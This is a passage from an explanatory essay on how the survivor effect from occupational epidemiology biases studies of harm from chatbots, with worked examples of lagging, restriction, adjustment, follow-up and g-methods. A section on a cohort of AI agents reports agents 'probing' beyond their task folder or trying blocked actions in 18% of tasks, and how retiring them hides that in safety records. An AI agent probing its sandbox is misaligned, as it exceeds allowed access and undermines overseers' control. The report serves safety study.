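Workers with the highest exposure to undiluted oils died of stomach cancer at 1.86 times the rate of unexposed workers (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.97), but many other cancers showed no link with the fluids. The researchers warn against concluding that the fluids don't cause those cancers before ruling out the survivor effect, possibly with g-methods.

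A long lag made less difference in a Norwegian study. In *Occupational exposures and kidney cancer among 25 000 male offshore petroleum industry workers*, a 20-year lag seemed to raise the estimated risks from benzene and crude oil but hardly changed those from asbestos and welding fumes. Even with the lag, risk didn't rise steadily with exposure to any of the four.

### Four years of changing chatbots

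To lag exposures, researchers need a plausible estimate of how long the harm takes to appear, a long history of exposure, and an exposure that either stays the same or changes in ways they can measure. General-purpose chatbots currently meet none of these requirements.

Few people used general-purpose chatbots before ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, so the record is only about four years long. A 21-year lag would discard all of it until late 2043. A two-year lag would leave at most two years of exposure, and only for people who started early.

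Research on mobile phones and brain tumors had a similar problem. According to Kundi and Hutter, almost all the studies that recruited patients up to 2004 included nobody who had used a phone for more than 17 years, and most patients had used one for much less. Estimates of the average latency of brain tumors range from 22 to 38 years, so nearly all of these tumors must have begun before the patients had a phone.

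Kundi and Hutter suggest that phones might instead make existing tumors grow faster, so that doctors find them sooner. Their approximate formula for the resulting relative risk is:

**relative risk = exp(slope × years by which diagnosis comes earlier)**

The slope measures how steeply a disease becomes more common with age. For brain tumors in adults, it is at most about 0.05. In one model of phone use, diagnosis comes earlier by an amount equal to 32% of the time a person has used a phone. Ten years of use would then raise the risk by about 17%, but one year would raise it by less than 2%, which a study could easily miss. The theory about phones is unproven, but a chatbot that brought forward depression in people who would have developed it anyway could also have an effect too small to detect at first.

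The technology can also change during the wait, so someone who uses chatbots for ten years will not have the same exposure throughout. Mobile phones went from analog to digital, and chatbots change much faster. Someone who used ChatGPT from January 2024 to March 2026 would have encountered at least three default models. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024. It made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Parikh and colleagues list such changes among the main difficulties for their proposed study of adolescents.

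The autoworkers' exposure also changed over time, as factories switched to more refined oils and their air became cleaner. But the researchers had several hundred air measurements and could express every year's exposure in milligrams per cubic meter. There is no comparable unit for how flattering or engaging a chatbot is.

### Recording the model version

A partial solution is to record how long each person used each version. Suppose only model B causes a certain harm. One user spends 500 hours with model B and 100 with model C, while another spends all 600 hours with model C. Their total use is the same, so an analyst who compared only total hours would miss the danger that comparing hours with model B could reveal.

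A log would need the date of every update as well as the model's name, because GPT-4o kept its name when an update in April 2025 made it excessively flattering. Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier conversations in the same month, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

ChatGPT may switch models mid-chat when the subject becomes sensitive or emotional, according to an announcement cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Researchers who recorded only the model a user had selected would record the wrong model most often in these conversations, which are the ones they most want to study.

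Splitting exposure by version also leaves less data on each one. Data on a version that was available for five months can show whether it caused harm within weeks. If the harm takes two years to appear, people will have used several other versions by then.

### Updates as natural experiments

Model updates can also help researchers, because a provider usually decides when to release one without regard to any individual user's health. A sudden change in users' health soon after an update is therefore some evidence that the update caused it. Parikh and colleagues recommend using new AI laws and changes in safety filters in the same way.

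Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. For each topic, they tested whether its share of posts began to rise or fall faster around any of twelve model releases, using this formula:

**share of posts = starting share + sum over past releases of (change in slope × days since release)**

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it began to increase around the release of GPT-4o. Researchers studying these posts built a monitoring method that could have detected the increase by October 2024, about six months before the model's flattery became a public controversy.

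Dai and colleagues don't claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the rise. Their formula allowed changes only at the twelve release dates, so it would have placed a change with another cause at whichever of those dates fitted best. People also post about what seems new or upsetting, and posts about everyday uses became rarer as ChatGPT became familiar. That decline alone would raise the share of posts about emotional topics, although it wouldn't explain why the rise began when it did.

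An update can also change who stays, which is a larger problem for natural experiments. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them dependent on it. An update makes it less affectionate, and within a month 60 of the dependent users and 20 of the others leave. The dependent share of active users falls from 10% to 4.3%, though nobody has recovered. Some of those who left may be worse off, or may have moved to a more affectionate rival chatbot.

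The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that this concern is realistic. In the week after its release, 1,332 posts in the Reddit forum complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of these posts involved emotional use of ChatGPT, although such use accounts for only about 2% of messages. The backlash led OpenAI to temporarily bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

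Researchers would have to list everyone active the day before an update and follow all of them, including those who leave, to avoid mistaking departures for recovery. A provider could also give the update to a randomly chosen half of its users first, which would rule out other events that week as an explanation.

### What is known about timing

Morrin and colleagues studied accounts of mental harm that contain some of the little available evidence on timing. In the 64 of 185 accounts that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months, and the middle half ranged from 5 to 24 months. These figures don't show how long the harm took to appear, because people may have kept using the chatbot after the harm began. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 accounts that gave a duration, but subtracting this from 12 wouldn't give the time to onset either, because the two medians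 come from different sets of accounts.

The short history of chatbots makes quick harms look more typical than they are. Suppose that 100 people start using a chatbot every month for three years, and that it harms ten people in each monthly group after six months and another ten after 30 months. By the end, 30 groups have had time for the quick harm to appear, but only six have had time for the slow one. Researchers would find 300 quick cases and 60 slow ones, even though both harms affect the same share of users. Morrin and colleagues stopped collecting data in February 2026, so they couldn't have found a harm that takes four years of ChatGPT use to appear.

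In most of the 86 accounts that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention the flattering update and the new memory feature as possible reasons, but also the growth in users. The support group's form opened that August, which may also have favored recent cases.

Most experiments are too short to detect harms that take years to appear. The experiments described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lasted three to twelve weeks. Companies hold most of the longer records of chatbot use, and outside researchers can't see them.

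The year-long Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues is among the longest follow-ups of chatbot users. About half of the participants had already used the service for over a year when they joined, so the study missed any harms that had made other users quit before it began. Most participants who missed the second survey had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, and could no longer be contacted.

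In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for follow-up. The remaining data would make heavy use look worse than it is if the missing heavy users were mostly content, and better if they were mostly struggling. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but they acknowledge that this can't correct for causes they didn't measure. They also had no information about changes to Character.AI's models during the study.

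Long-term evidence on teenagers is even scarcer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. This finding doesn't rule out harm that takes longer to appear than the study lasted.

### Early signs in place of late outcomes

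Researchers can measure something that changes sooner than the harm itself, such as sleep, time spent with friends or the ability to do a task without AI. Epidemiologists call this a surrogate outcome. The colonoscopy studies measured how often doctors found growths, because doctors who find fewer may miss cancers that appear years later. Measuring early also means that fewer people have left by then.

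Sleep loss and isolation are plausible early signs of mental harm from chatbots. Of the accounts Morrin and colleagues studied, 15.7% mentioned lost sleep and more than half mentioned isolation. But the accounts can't show whether these problems came before more serious ones, or how often they occur in users who never become ill.

Even a substitute that is closely linked to the late outcome can give the wrong answer. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the substitute on average, and improving the substitute is good for the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. An example shows how this could happen with a chatbot redesign that affects users' sleep:

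| | Resilient users | Vulnerable users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average change in sleep per night | +20 minutes | −60 minutes | +12 minutes |
| Change in later cases of depression | −3 | +20 | +17 |

The redesign causes 17 more cases of depression even though more sleep is good for both groups and the average user sleeps longer. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives a commercial example. A streaming service could greatly increase viewing among loyal subscribers while slightly reducing it among those close to canceling. Total viewing would rise, but more people would cancel. Reporting the substitute measure separately for vulnerable users would expose the problem if researchers knew who those users were.

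A substitute can also mislead if the exposure affects the outcome in another way. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, consistently over a week. Zhang and colleagues found that, a year later, heavier users spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. Both could be true if a companion comforts people each evening but gradually replaces their friends. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends following users beyond a single session for this reason.

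Time with other people would be a better early sign than mood after a chat, but still a weak one. In Zhang and colleagues' data, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, on average. A difference of one standard deviation in time with others was associated with a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations through time with others.

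*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) summarizes the conditions statisticians have found that rule out the surrogate paradox, and their ways to limit how many people could have a good early result that hides later harm. For chatbots, the main obstacle is a lack of data. To learn whether lost sleep or a falling skill score predicts lasting harm, researchers need to measure the early sign and the later harm in the same people, several years apart, including people who have stopped using the chatbot.

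## Simple corrections and whether they carry over

Epidemiologists still disagreed about how to correct for the survivor effect more than a century after Ogle described unfit miners leaving the pits. *The Evolving Concept of the Healthy Worker Survivor Effect* (Arrighi and Hertz-Picciotto, 1994) reviewed four methods: keeping only people followed for a minimum number of years, lagging exposure, adjusting for employment status, and the earliest g-methods. *Evolving Methods for Inference in the Presence of Healthy Worker Survivor Bias* (Buckley, Keil and colleagues, 2015) updated that review with causal diagrams. By then, faster computers had made the g-methods much easier to use, but few occupational epidemiologists had adopted them.

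Practice has changed little since. Only three of the 16 radiation studies that Park and colleagues reviewed tried to correct for the survivor effect, and all three did so by adjusting for length of employment. All 16 lagged exposure, but only to allow for latency. The checklists that reviewers commonly use to grade studies have no separate category for the survivor effect, so a study can ignore it and still get the highest grade.

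Five corrections need no advanced statistics. An analyst can compare heavily exposed people with lightly exposed ones, include only people who stayed, or adjust for whether and how long each person stayed. Researchers planning a new study can also enroll everyone at first use and keep following them after they leave.

### Comparing heavy with light exposure

The first correction compares members of the same group who had different amounts of exposure, rather than comparing the group with the general population. It assumes that these members don't differ in anything else that affects their health.

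The choice of comparison group can greatly change the estimated harm. In *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)*, the workers died of stomach cancer at 1.10 times the rate of the general population, a small excess that could be due to chance. Comparing the workers most exposed to undiluted oils with unexposed colleagues gave the ratio of 1.86 mentioned earlier. Part of the gap arises because the 1.10 is an average over everyone in the factories, exposed or not.

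Lung cancer showed the opposite pattern. The workers' death rate from lung cancer was 1.07 times the national rate, but it was generally no higher in workers exposed to oil-based fluids than in unexposed ones. Many of the unexposed worked in assembly. If assembly workers smoked more than machinists, that could have hidden a hazard from the fluids, but the researchers had no data on smoking.

A provider can easily compare heavy with light users, because its log contains everyone's hours. This avoids bias from differences between users and non-users, such as education, but not from differences between heavy and light users, such as loneliness. People who quit can also distort the comparison, because someone who leaves after a bad first month counts as a light user. A harm that drives people away can therefore make heavy use look safer than light use. Comparing people whom the provider randomly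 assigned to different versions of a model works better, as long as the analyst counts everyone assigned, including those who quit.

An incident database covers only people who were harmed and rarely records how much they used the system, so it has no lightly exposed group for comparison. A comparison requires exposure figures from another source. For example, a regulator could compare two driverless car companies by dividing each one's crash reports by its mileage.

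### Keeping only people who stayed

Another approach is to exclude people who left early, on the assumption that the survivor effect has ended among those who remain. Arrighi and Hertz-Picciotto (1996), in *Controlling the healthy worker survivor effect*, tested this on 2,802 men from a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington. Of these men, 104 had died of respiratory cancer, a known effect of the arsenic in the air. When the analysis kept only men followed for at least 10 or 15 years, most of the estimated risks fell slightly, although removing the survivor effect should usually raise them. With a 20-year minimum the estimates rose sharply, but the comparison group then had only three such deaths.

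Arrighi and Hertz-Picciotto judged this method inadequate. They knew of no good evidence that the survivor effect stops after a fixed number of years, and healthier people may keep taking less time off work throughout their careers.

Thygesen and colleagues got a similar result in the Danish study of electricians when they included only men who had worked as electricians for at least two of the previous three years. Those who stayed in the trade still died at 0.79 times the rate of other men, and those who left died at 1.90 times that rate. Without the restriction, the figures were 0.77 and 1.80.

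Limiting an analysis to people who are still active can create a bias. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot heavily and 1,000 start using it lightly. Each group includes 200 vulnerable people, of whom 30% will become depressed in the next year, compared with 5% of the others. Heavy use has no effect on depression, but it is tiring, especially for vulnerable people. Among heavy users, 80% of the vulnerable and 20% of the others soon quit. Among light users, 20% of the vulnerable and 10% of the others soon quit. The table shows how many become depressed.

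| | Light users | Heavy users | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 1.00 |
| Still active | 84 of 880 (9.5%) | 44 of 680 (6.5%) | 0.68 |
| Quit | 16 of 120 (13.3%) | 56 of 320 (17.5%) | 1.31 |

Among active users, heavy use appears to cut the risk of depression by a third. Being active is a collider, because both heavy use and vulnerability affect it. Few of the heavy users who remain active are vulnerable. Even if heavy use had raised everyone's risk by 40%, active heavy users would still have had slightly less depression than active light users.

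An analyst whose log covers only active users has already made this restriction and needs to undo it. Requiring a minimum period of use is also risky. Dropping people who tried a chatbot once or twice has little effect on the results if the harm takes months of use to develop, but it excludes anyone whom a single conversation pushed into a crisis.

An analyst using an incident database can't restrict the data to active users, but could make a similar mistake by counting only incidents involving products still in service. That would exclude Cruise's driverless cars in California and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which have both left the market, and the remaining products would look safer than AI products in general have been.

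### Adjusting for activity or length of use

An analyst can keep people who stopped using the system in the data and adjust for their leaving by comparing active users with active users and former users with former users, or by comparing people who used the system for the same total time. The method assumes that earlier exposure doesn't affect who leaves.

In the chatbot example, heavy use causes some people to quit, so this assumption is false. Combining the "still active" and "quit" rows by the usual method gives an adjusted risk ratio of 0.83. The simple comparison of everyone who started gives the correct ratio, 1.00.

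Adjustment can also help. At the Tacoma smelter, men with the highest arsenic exposure died of respiratory cancer at 2.3 times the rate of those with the lowest. After Arrighi and Hertz-Picciotto adjusted for whether each man was still employed, the ratio rose to 2.7, and the estimates for most other exposure levels rose too.

Garcia, Picciotto and colleagues, in *Assessment of the healthy worker survivor effect in cancer studies*, give three conditions that together make ordinary adjustment fail:

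- leaving work predicts later exposure
- leaving work is associated with the disease
- earlier exposure makes people more likely to leave

A chatbot provider can check two of these conditions from its log. Leaving ends a person's exposure to that chatbot, and the log shows whether heavy users leave sooner than light users. The log can't show whether people who left became ill more often, which is the condition that matters most for measuring harm.

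*Occupational exposures and kidney cancer among 25 000 male offshore petroleum industry workers* shows how uneven the results of adjustment can be. This Norwegian study covers men who worked on oil platforms between 1965 and 1998. The researchers compared 169 men who developed kidney cancer between 1999 and 2021 with 2,090 who didn't. Each extra decade of offshore work was associated with a 20% lower rate of the disease, which suggests that men at higher risk had left earlier.

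For each substance, the table compares the most exposed third of the exposed men with unexposed men. A figure below 1 makes the substance look protective. All the figures allow for age, weight and smoking.

| Substance | No correction | Adjusted for length of employment | Also with a 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Crude oil | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| Degreasing agents | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
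| Asbestos | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Welding fumes | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

After the corrections, benzene, crude oil and degreasing agents no longer appeared protective. The estimate for asbestos also rose but stayed below 1, and the one for welding fumes hardly changed. The confidence intervals for all five figures in the last column include 1, and the researchers conclude that they can neither confirm nor exclude a hazard.

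The researchers also checked whether exposure made men leave their jobs. Men with high recent exposure to benzene or crude oil were less likely to leave than other men, while those with high asbestos exposure may have been more likely to leave (hazard ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.50). Exposure to degreasing agents or welding fumes had no clear link to leaving, so ordinary adjustment should be suitable for these two. It worked as hoped for degreasing agents, but welding fumes, a suspected cause of kidney cancer, still looked protective. Either this is chance, or length of employment is too crude a measure of the men's health.

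The researchers always adjusted for length of employment, even when exposure seemed to affect leaving. They argued that this often adds less bias than it removes. That may be true of oil workers, but in the chatbot example the adjustment only adds bias. Park and colleagues also warn that adjusting for length of employment as a fixed trait can leave some of the bias or amplify it.

Adjusting for length of use is especially risky with a chatbot that makes people dependent. Suppose a provider makes a chatbot more affectionate, so people use it for twelve months instead of six and lose friends because of the extra months. An analyst who compares people with the same number of months on the old and new versions will find no difference in friends lost, because the new version causes harm by lengthening use. Usage logs can support this adjustment if they show that the version doesn't affect how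 long people stay, but dependency makes that unlikely.

The adjustment does not help with incident databases. Most of the accounts of mental harm that Morrin and colleagues studied did not include how long the person had used the system, and even complete records would leave out the unharmed users needed for comparison.

### Enrolling everyone at first use

Enrolling everyone at first use avoids left truncation, the loss of people who started and stopped before observation began. This assumes that researchers can identify each person's first use and that people had no important exposure before it.

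*Left Truncation, Susceptibility, and Bias in Occupational Cohort Studies* (Applebaum, Malloy and Eisen, 2011) simulated 500 workforces of 5,000 people each to measure the bias from left truncation. In one version, exposure raised the risk of death for a susceptible quarter of workers and had no effect on the rest. Among workers still employed when the study began, 24% of those hired less than 15 years earlier were susceptible, compared with 20% of those hired 15 to 30 years earlier and 12% of those hired before that. In the last two groups, exposure appeared slightly protective on average.

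This bias arose only when workers differed in how strongly the exposure affected them. The estimates stayed correct if workers differed only in how prone they were to the disease regardless of exposure. People probably differ in how they respond to a chatbot, as they do with most exposures, so a study of long-standing users would tend to miss the people the chatbot affects most.

Real cohorts often include some people who started before monitoring did. Lee and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at Korean radiation workers hired since 1996, when monitoring began. Only 13% of their participants had started earlier, so left truncation could not have distorted the results much.

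The Norwegian cohort may have had a bigger problem, because its members had to be alive in 1998 and willing to answer a survey. They developed kidney cancer at 0.99 times the national rate. An earlier study, which identified offshore workers from official registers, found 1.3 times the rate of people working onshore. That estimate was imprecise (0.8 to 1.9) and used a different comparison group, so left truncation is only one possible reason for the difference.

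For a chatbot, a gap of even a few weeks between first use and enrollment in a study can matter. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new users have a crisis in their first two months and all 50 quit. A study that recruits people who have used the chatbot for at least three months will include none of them.

A provider could instead list every account opened in a given month and keep that list fixed. It would have to add each account as it opens, because a list rebuilt a year later would miss accounts deleted in the meantime. If the provider has to erase someone's data, it can keep a count of erased accounts by the month they opened, so that researchers know how many accounts are missing.

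New accounts don't always belong to new users, because many people try several chatbots. Someone who opens an account today may have used another chatbot for three years. Researchers would need to ask people with new accounts about their past use and analyze true beginners separately. In Applebaum and colleagues' simulations, including people hired within 15 years of the study's start caused little bias, but the safe period is shorter for diseases that develop faster. For a harm that develops in weeks, even a few months of earlier use could bias the results.

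A study of beginners and a study of current users also answer different questions. The review *The Healthy Worker Survivor Effect* stresses that researchers should identify both the effect they want to estimate and the population it applies to. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager open an account needs to know the risk to beginners, while a provider deciding how many counselors to hire needs to know how many of its current users are in trouble.

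Researchers can apply a version of this method to products in incident databases. They could list every companion chatbot launched in a year, rather than only those that became notorious, and search for incidents involving each one from its launch. They could then report what share of the products were linked to a reported suicide within two years. This would give the database a denominator of products, though not of people, and it would still miss unreported harms.

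### Following people who leave

The most direct correction is to find out what happens to people after they leave. Picciotto, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Healthy worker survivor bias*, tested how much this helps using data on the Michigan autoworkers. They first analyzed deaths up to 1994, whether or not the worker was still employed, then repeated the analysis without any records from after a worker left. The table compares death rates if everyone had five years of exposure to undiluted oils with death rates if nobody had any.

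| Cause of death | Following everyone | Stopping when people leave |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Heart disease | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 1.09 | 0.79 |

The shorter follow-up made a hazard look beneficial. It lost 36% of the person-years but 83% of the deaths, leaving 1,617 of 9,427. Both analyses used g-estimation, and the researchers also tried weighting the remaining workers to stand in for those who had left. The weighting didn't correct the estimates, probably because the company's records didn't include warning signs, such as chest pain, that might have made people quit. An ordinary log of active users also omits the warning signs that might make people stop using a system.

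To follow people who leave, a provider or an independent research team would need permission to contact them, and it matters when they ask for it. Suppose 5,000 people have left a chatbot and 1,000 of them were harmed. If researchers write to all 5,000 afterwards, and 60% of the unharmed but only 30% of the harmed reply, 11% of the replies will come from harmed people, although the true share is 20%.

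Asking everyone to take part when they open an account avoids some of this problem, since nobody can refuse because of a harm that hasn't happened yet. Vulnerable people may still refuse more often. Suppose 10,000 people open accounts, and 2,000 of them are vulnerable. If 30% of the vulnerable people and 5% of the others will come to harm, the true risk is 10%. But if only half of the vulnerable people and 80% of the others agree to take part, the study will find 8.4%. Researchers who know from an anonymous question at sign-up that a fifth of new users are vulnerable could correct the estimate, as long as the vulnerable people who agreed are similar to those who refused.

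Linking accounts to health or employment records would reduce the need for replies, and it is the only way to learn about people who have died. In the Danish electricians study, researchers could track men's hospital treatment, sick leave, unemployment and deaths because every citizen has a personal identification number that appears in all the registers. Norway has assigned similar numbers since 1960. A chatbot account may contain only an email address, so researchers would have to ask for more identifying details, and asking would itself deter some people.

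Linkage also has to cover later exposure. The Norwegian researchers could trace kidney cancers up to 2021, but their job histories stopped in 1998, so they couldn't tell when men left work after that date and had to rule out the g-methods they would have preferred. Following former chatbot users' health without asking whether they had moved to another chatbot would be the equivalent mistake.

Health registers would also miss many of the harms people worry about. They record deaths, hospital admissions and sometimes prescriptions, but not lost friendships or attachment to a chatbot. Researchers would still need to contact people directly to learn about those.

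The combined data would be very sensitive, since they could connect someone's late-night conversations with a psychiatric diagnosis. One safeguard is to divide the work so that researchers never see names and the provider never sees diagnoses. The provider would send identifying details to an independent body, which would match them to health records and give researchers the results under a code. The provider would separately send researchers hours of use and model versions under the same code, but no conversations. The researchers would also have to avoid publishing figures for groups so small that readers could identify someone.

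Some people would refuse even so. Someone who has told a chatbot about an abusive partner or a crime has good reason not to give their real name, and a patient may not want any company near their medical records. People who depend on a companion chatbot may worry that researchers will try to take it away. Teenagers would often need a parent's permission, which would exclude many who talk to a chatbot about their parents. People who refuse may face a different risk of harm than people who agree, and researchers can report how many refused but not what happened to them.

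Providers might refuse too, because people suing them could use evidence that their product made users ill. A regulator may therefore have to require such a study or pay for it. For harms that make people leave, following a fixed group of new users is still the best of these corrections. A provider could learn more from following even a few thousand people well than from logging every active user, but a group that size would be too small to measure very rare harms, such as suicide.

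The curator of an incident database can follow up reported cases, for example to record that an injured person later died or that a court dismissed a claim. This improves the description of those cases but doesn't help estimate how common the harm is, because it adds no information about unreported cases.

### A cohort of AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks, don't have these problems with consent. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed agents much as epidemiologists follow nurses or factory workers. They studied the agents themselves rather than people exposed to them. Each agent was enrolled at its first task, and its working life was measured in completed tasks.

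In their safety study, 200 agents built on nine models worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The researchers recorded "curiosity", which meant opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need, and "probing", which meant going outside the folder or trying something blocked. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for an agent that had been curious earlier in a task as for one that had never been curious (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). A second study followed 106 agents through 20 tasks each. Neither study lost any agents or task records.

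The researchers could collect such complete data because they controlled the computers the agents worked on. An agent can't refuse to take part, delete its account or move to a rival. Jiang and Colditz caution that their results don't show how agents behave in ordinary use, where operators also have reasons to shut some of them down.

Retiring agents that misbehave would bring back the survivor effect. In the safety study, 72 of the 200 agents probed at least once. Together they probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks, or 18%, and the rate barely changed from the first tasks to the last. If an operator had retired each agent after the first task in which it probed, the other 128 agents would still have completed 2,304 tasks, and the 72 would have completed between one and 18 each. The records would then show probing in 72 tasks out of a total between 2,376 and 3,600, or only 2% to 3%.

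The share of agents that ever probed would still be 36%, because it would include every agent that started. But an analyst looking only at agents still running after the last task would find none that had ever probed, and might conclude that the agents were safe or had learned to behave. If the operator replaced each retired agent with a new one, the number running would stay at 200 and would not show that a third of the original group had been retired.

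Jiang and Colditz's rule for missing data is to stop counting an agent at its last completed task if a technical fault ends its work. That is reasonable for a power cut, which is unrelated to the agent's behavior. It would be wrong for an agent that a safety monitor had shut down for probing, because applying it assumes that the agent would otherwise have behaved like those still running. An operator should therefore record why each agent stopped, keep its logs and count a shutdown for misbehavior as an outcome. An operator that has also saved the agent's notes and settings can restart it in an isolated test environment to see what it would have done next, which epidemiologists cannot do with a worker who has quit.

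## G-methods and the data they need

Simple corrections fail when earlier exposure affects who stays exposed. G-methods are three statistical methods for this situation: the g-formula, inverse probability weighting and g-estimation. All three come from the work of James Robins, a physician who helped found an occupational health clinic at Yale. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) describes how lawyers in workers' compensation cases kept asking him whether a chemical had probably caused a worker's illness or death. He took statistics courses to find out how to answer and learned that most statisticians thought only randomized trials could show causation.

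Robins set out the problem in 1986 in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. Leaving a job ends exposure and is often a sign of poor health. If the job contributed to that poor health, a standard analysis can underestimate the harm whether or not it adjusts for leaving. Among chatbot users, distress could play the same role as poor health does among workers. Heavy use may cause distress, which then affects both whether people keep using the chatbot and their risk of later harm.

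### An example with two periods

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot heavily for six months, while 1,000 similar people don't use it at all. By the end, 40% of the users and 20% of the non-users are distressed. Among the users, 80% of the undistressed continue for another six months, but only 20% of the distressed do. The table shows how many of the users come to serious harm in the second six months.

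| Heavy users | People | Later harmed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not distressed, continue | 480 | 48 | 10% |
| Not distressed, stop | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Distressed, continue | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Distressed, stop | 320 | 96 | 30% |

Non-users have the same risks as people who stop, 5% if undistressed and 30% if distressed, so 100 of them come to harm.

Continuing raises the risk for both distressed and undistressed users. Yet overall, 14% of users who continued came to harm (80 of 560), compared with 23% of those who stopped (102 of 440). Continuing looks protective because most of the users who stopped were already distressed. Buckley and colleagues warn that the survivor effect can shrink an estimate or, as here, reverse it.

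Comparing users with non-users also underestimates the effect. In this example, the true effect of a year's heavy use is 12 percentage points. Without adjustment, people who used the chatbot for the whole year have a risk only 4 points higher than non-users (14% against 10%). The difference between users and non-users is 5 points among undistressed people and 10 points among distressed people.

Adjusting for distress leaves out the harm that the chatbot does by making people distressed. Half of the 400 distressed users would not have become distressed without the chatbot, but the adjusted comparison treats their distress as though it began before they used the chatbot.

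In real data, adjusting for distress can also create collider bias. If some people are vulnerable for unrecorded reasons, distressed non-users will tend to be more vulnerable than distressed users, whose distress may come from the chatbot alone. Comparing the two groups would make heavy use look safer than it is.

### The g-formula

The g-formula calculates the risk if everyone had followed the same plan of use. For two periods it is:

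**risk under a plan = sum over l of E[Y | a1, l, a2] × P(l | a1)**

Here a1 and a2 are chatbot use in the first and second periods, and l is whether a person is distressed in between. E[Y | a1, l, a2] is the risk of harm among people with that history, and P(l | a1) is the share of people with distress status l among those whose first-period use followed the plan.

| Plan | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
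| Always use | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% | 22% |
| Use, then stop | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% | 15% |
| Never use | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% | 10% |
| Use, then stop if distressed | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% | 18% |

The first six months of use add 5 points, entirely by causing distress, and continuing adds another 7. The formula gives the correct effects because it doesn't use the shares of distressed and undistressed users who chose to continue. Those shares distorted the simple comparison.

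The "g" stands for "generalized", because the formula also covers plans that depend on how people respond. The plan in the last row could represent a provider's policy of making distressed users take a long break. In this example, 22 cases of harm per 100 users would occur if everyone continued, and the plan would prevent 4 of them.

Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, give three assumptions behind g-methods:

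- consistency: what happened to people who followed a plan is what would have happened if someone had assigned them to it
- exchangeability: among people with the same recorded history, those who continued and those who stopped would have had the same risk if they had made the same choice
- positivity: at every level of distress, some people continued and some stopped

Robins thought of such data as coming from a trial that randomizes people twice, where the chance of treatment in the second round depends on how they are doing by then. Whether real data resemble this trial depends mainly on exchangeability, which an analyst can't check from the data.

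The calculation is simple here because distress is either present or absent. With dozens of measurements over many months, an analyst has to estimate each part of the formula with a statistical model. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a weakness of this approach that Robins called the null paradox. If the exposure has no effect, the usual models often can't all be correct at once, so the analyst finds an effect anyway. A larger sample makes the false finding more certain, which is a serious concern for a provider with hundreds of millions of users. The null paradox was one of Robins's reasons for developing the other two methods.

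### Inverse probability weighting

Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, presented weighting to epidemiologists as a way to estimate marginal structural models. Some people count more than others, so that they can represent similar people who made a different choice:

**weight = 1 ÷ probability of the choice a person made, given their recorded history**

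An undistressed user had an 80% chance of continuing, so each one who continued gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A distressed user had a 20% chance, so each one who continued gets a weight of 5. The 480 undistressed people who continued now count as 600, and the 80 distressed ones count as 400, which restores the original 1,000. The 48 harms in the undistressed group count as 60, and the 32 in the distressed group count as 160, for a total of 220, or 22%. This matches the g-formula's result for always using the chatbot.

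The same method works for people who stopped, with weights of 5 for the undistressed and 1.25 for the distressed. This gives 30 + 120 = 150 harms, or 15%. After weighting, the same share of people, 40%, is distressed among those who continue and those who stop.

The analyst has to model who continues, but not how heavy use leads to distress. The main drawback is that a few people can receive very large weights. If only 1% of the distressed users had continued, four people would represent all 400, and one more case of harm among the four would raise the estimate by 10 percentage points.

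### G-estimation

G-estimation starts with a guess at the effect and checks whether it fits. Suppose that continuing to use the chatbot raises a person's risk by an amount ψ (the Greek letter psi). If the analyst subtracts ψ from the outcomes of everyone who continued, the remainder should be the risk they would have had if they had stopped. Among people with the same history, this should be unrelated to whether they actually continued. The correct ψ is therefore the one that satisfies:

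**Cov(Y − ψ × A2, A2 | history) = 0**

Cov means covariance, which is zero when two quantities don't rise or fall together on average. A2 is 1 for people who continued and 0 for people who stopped.

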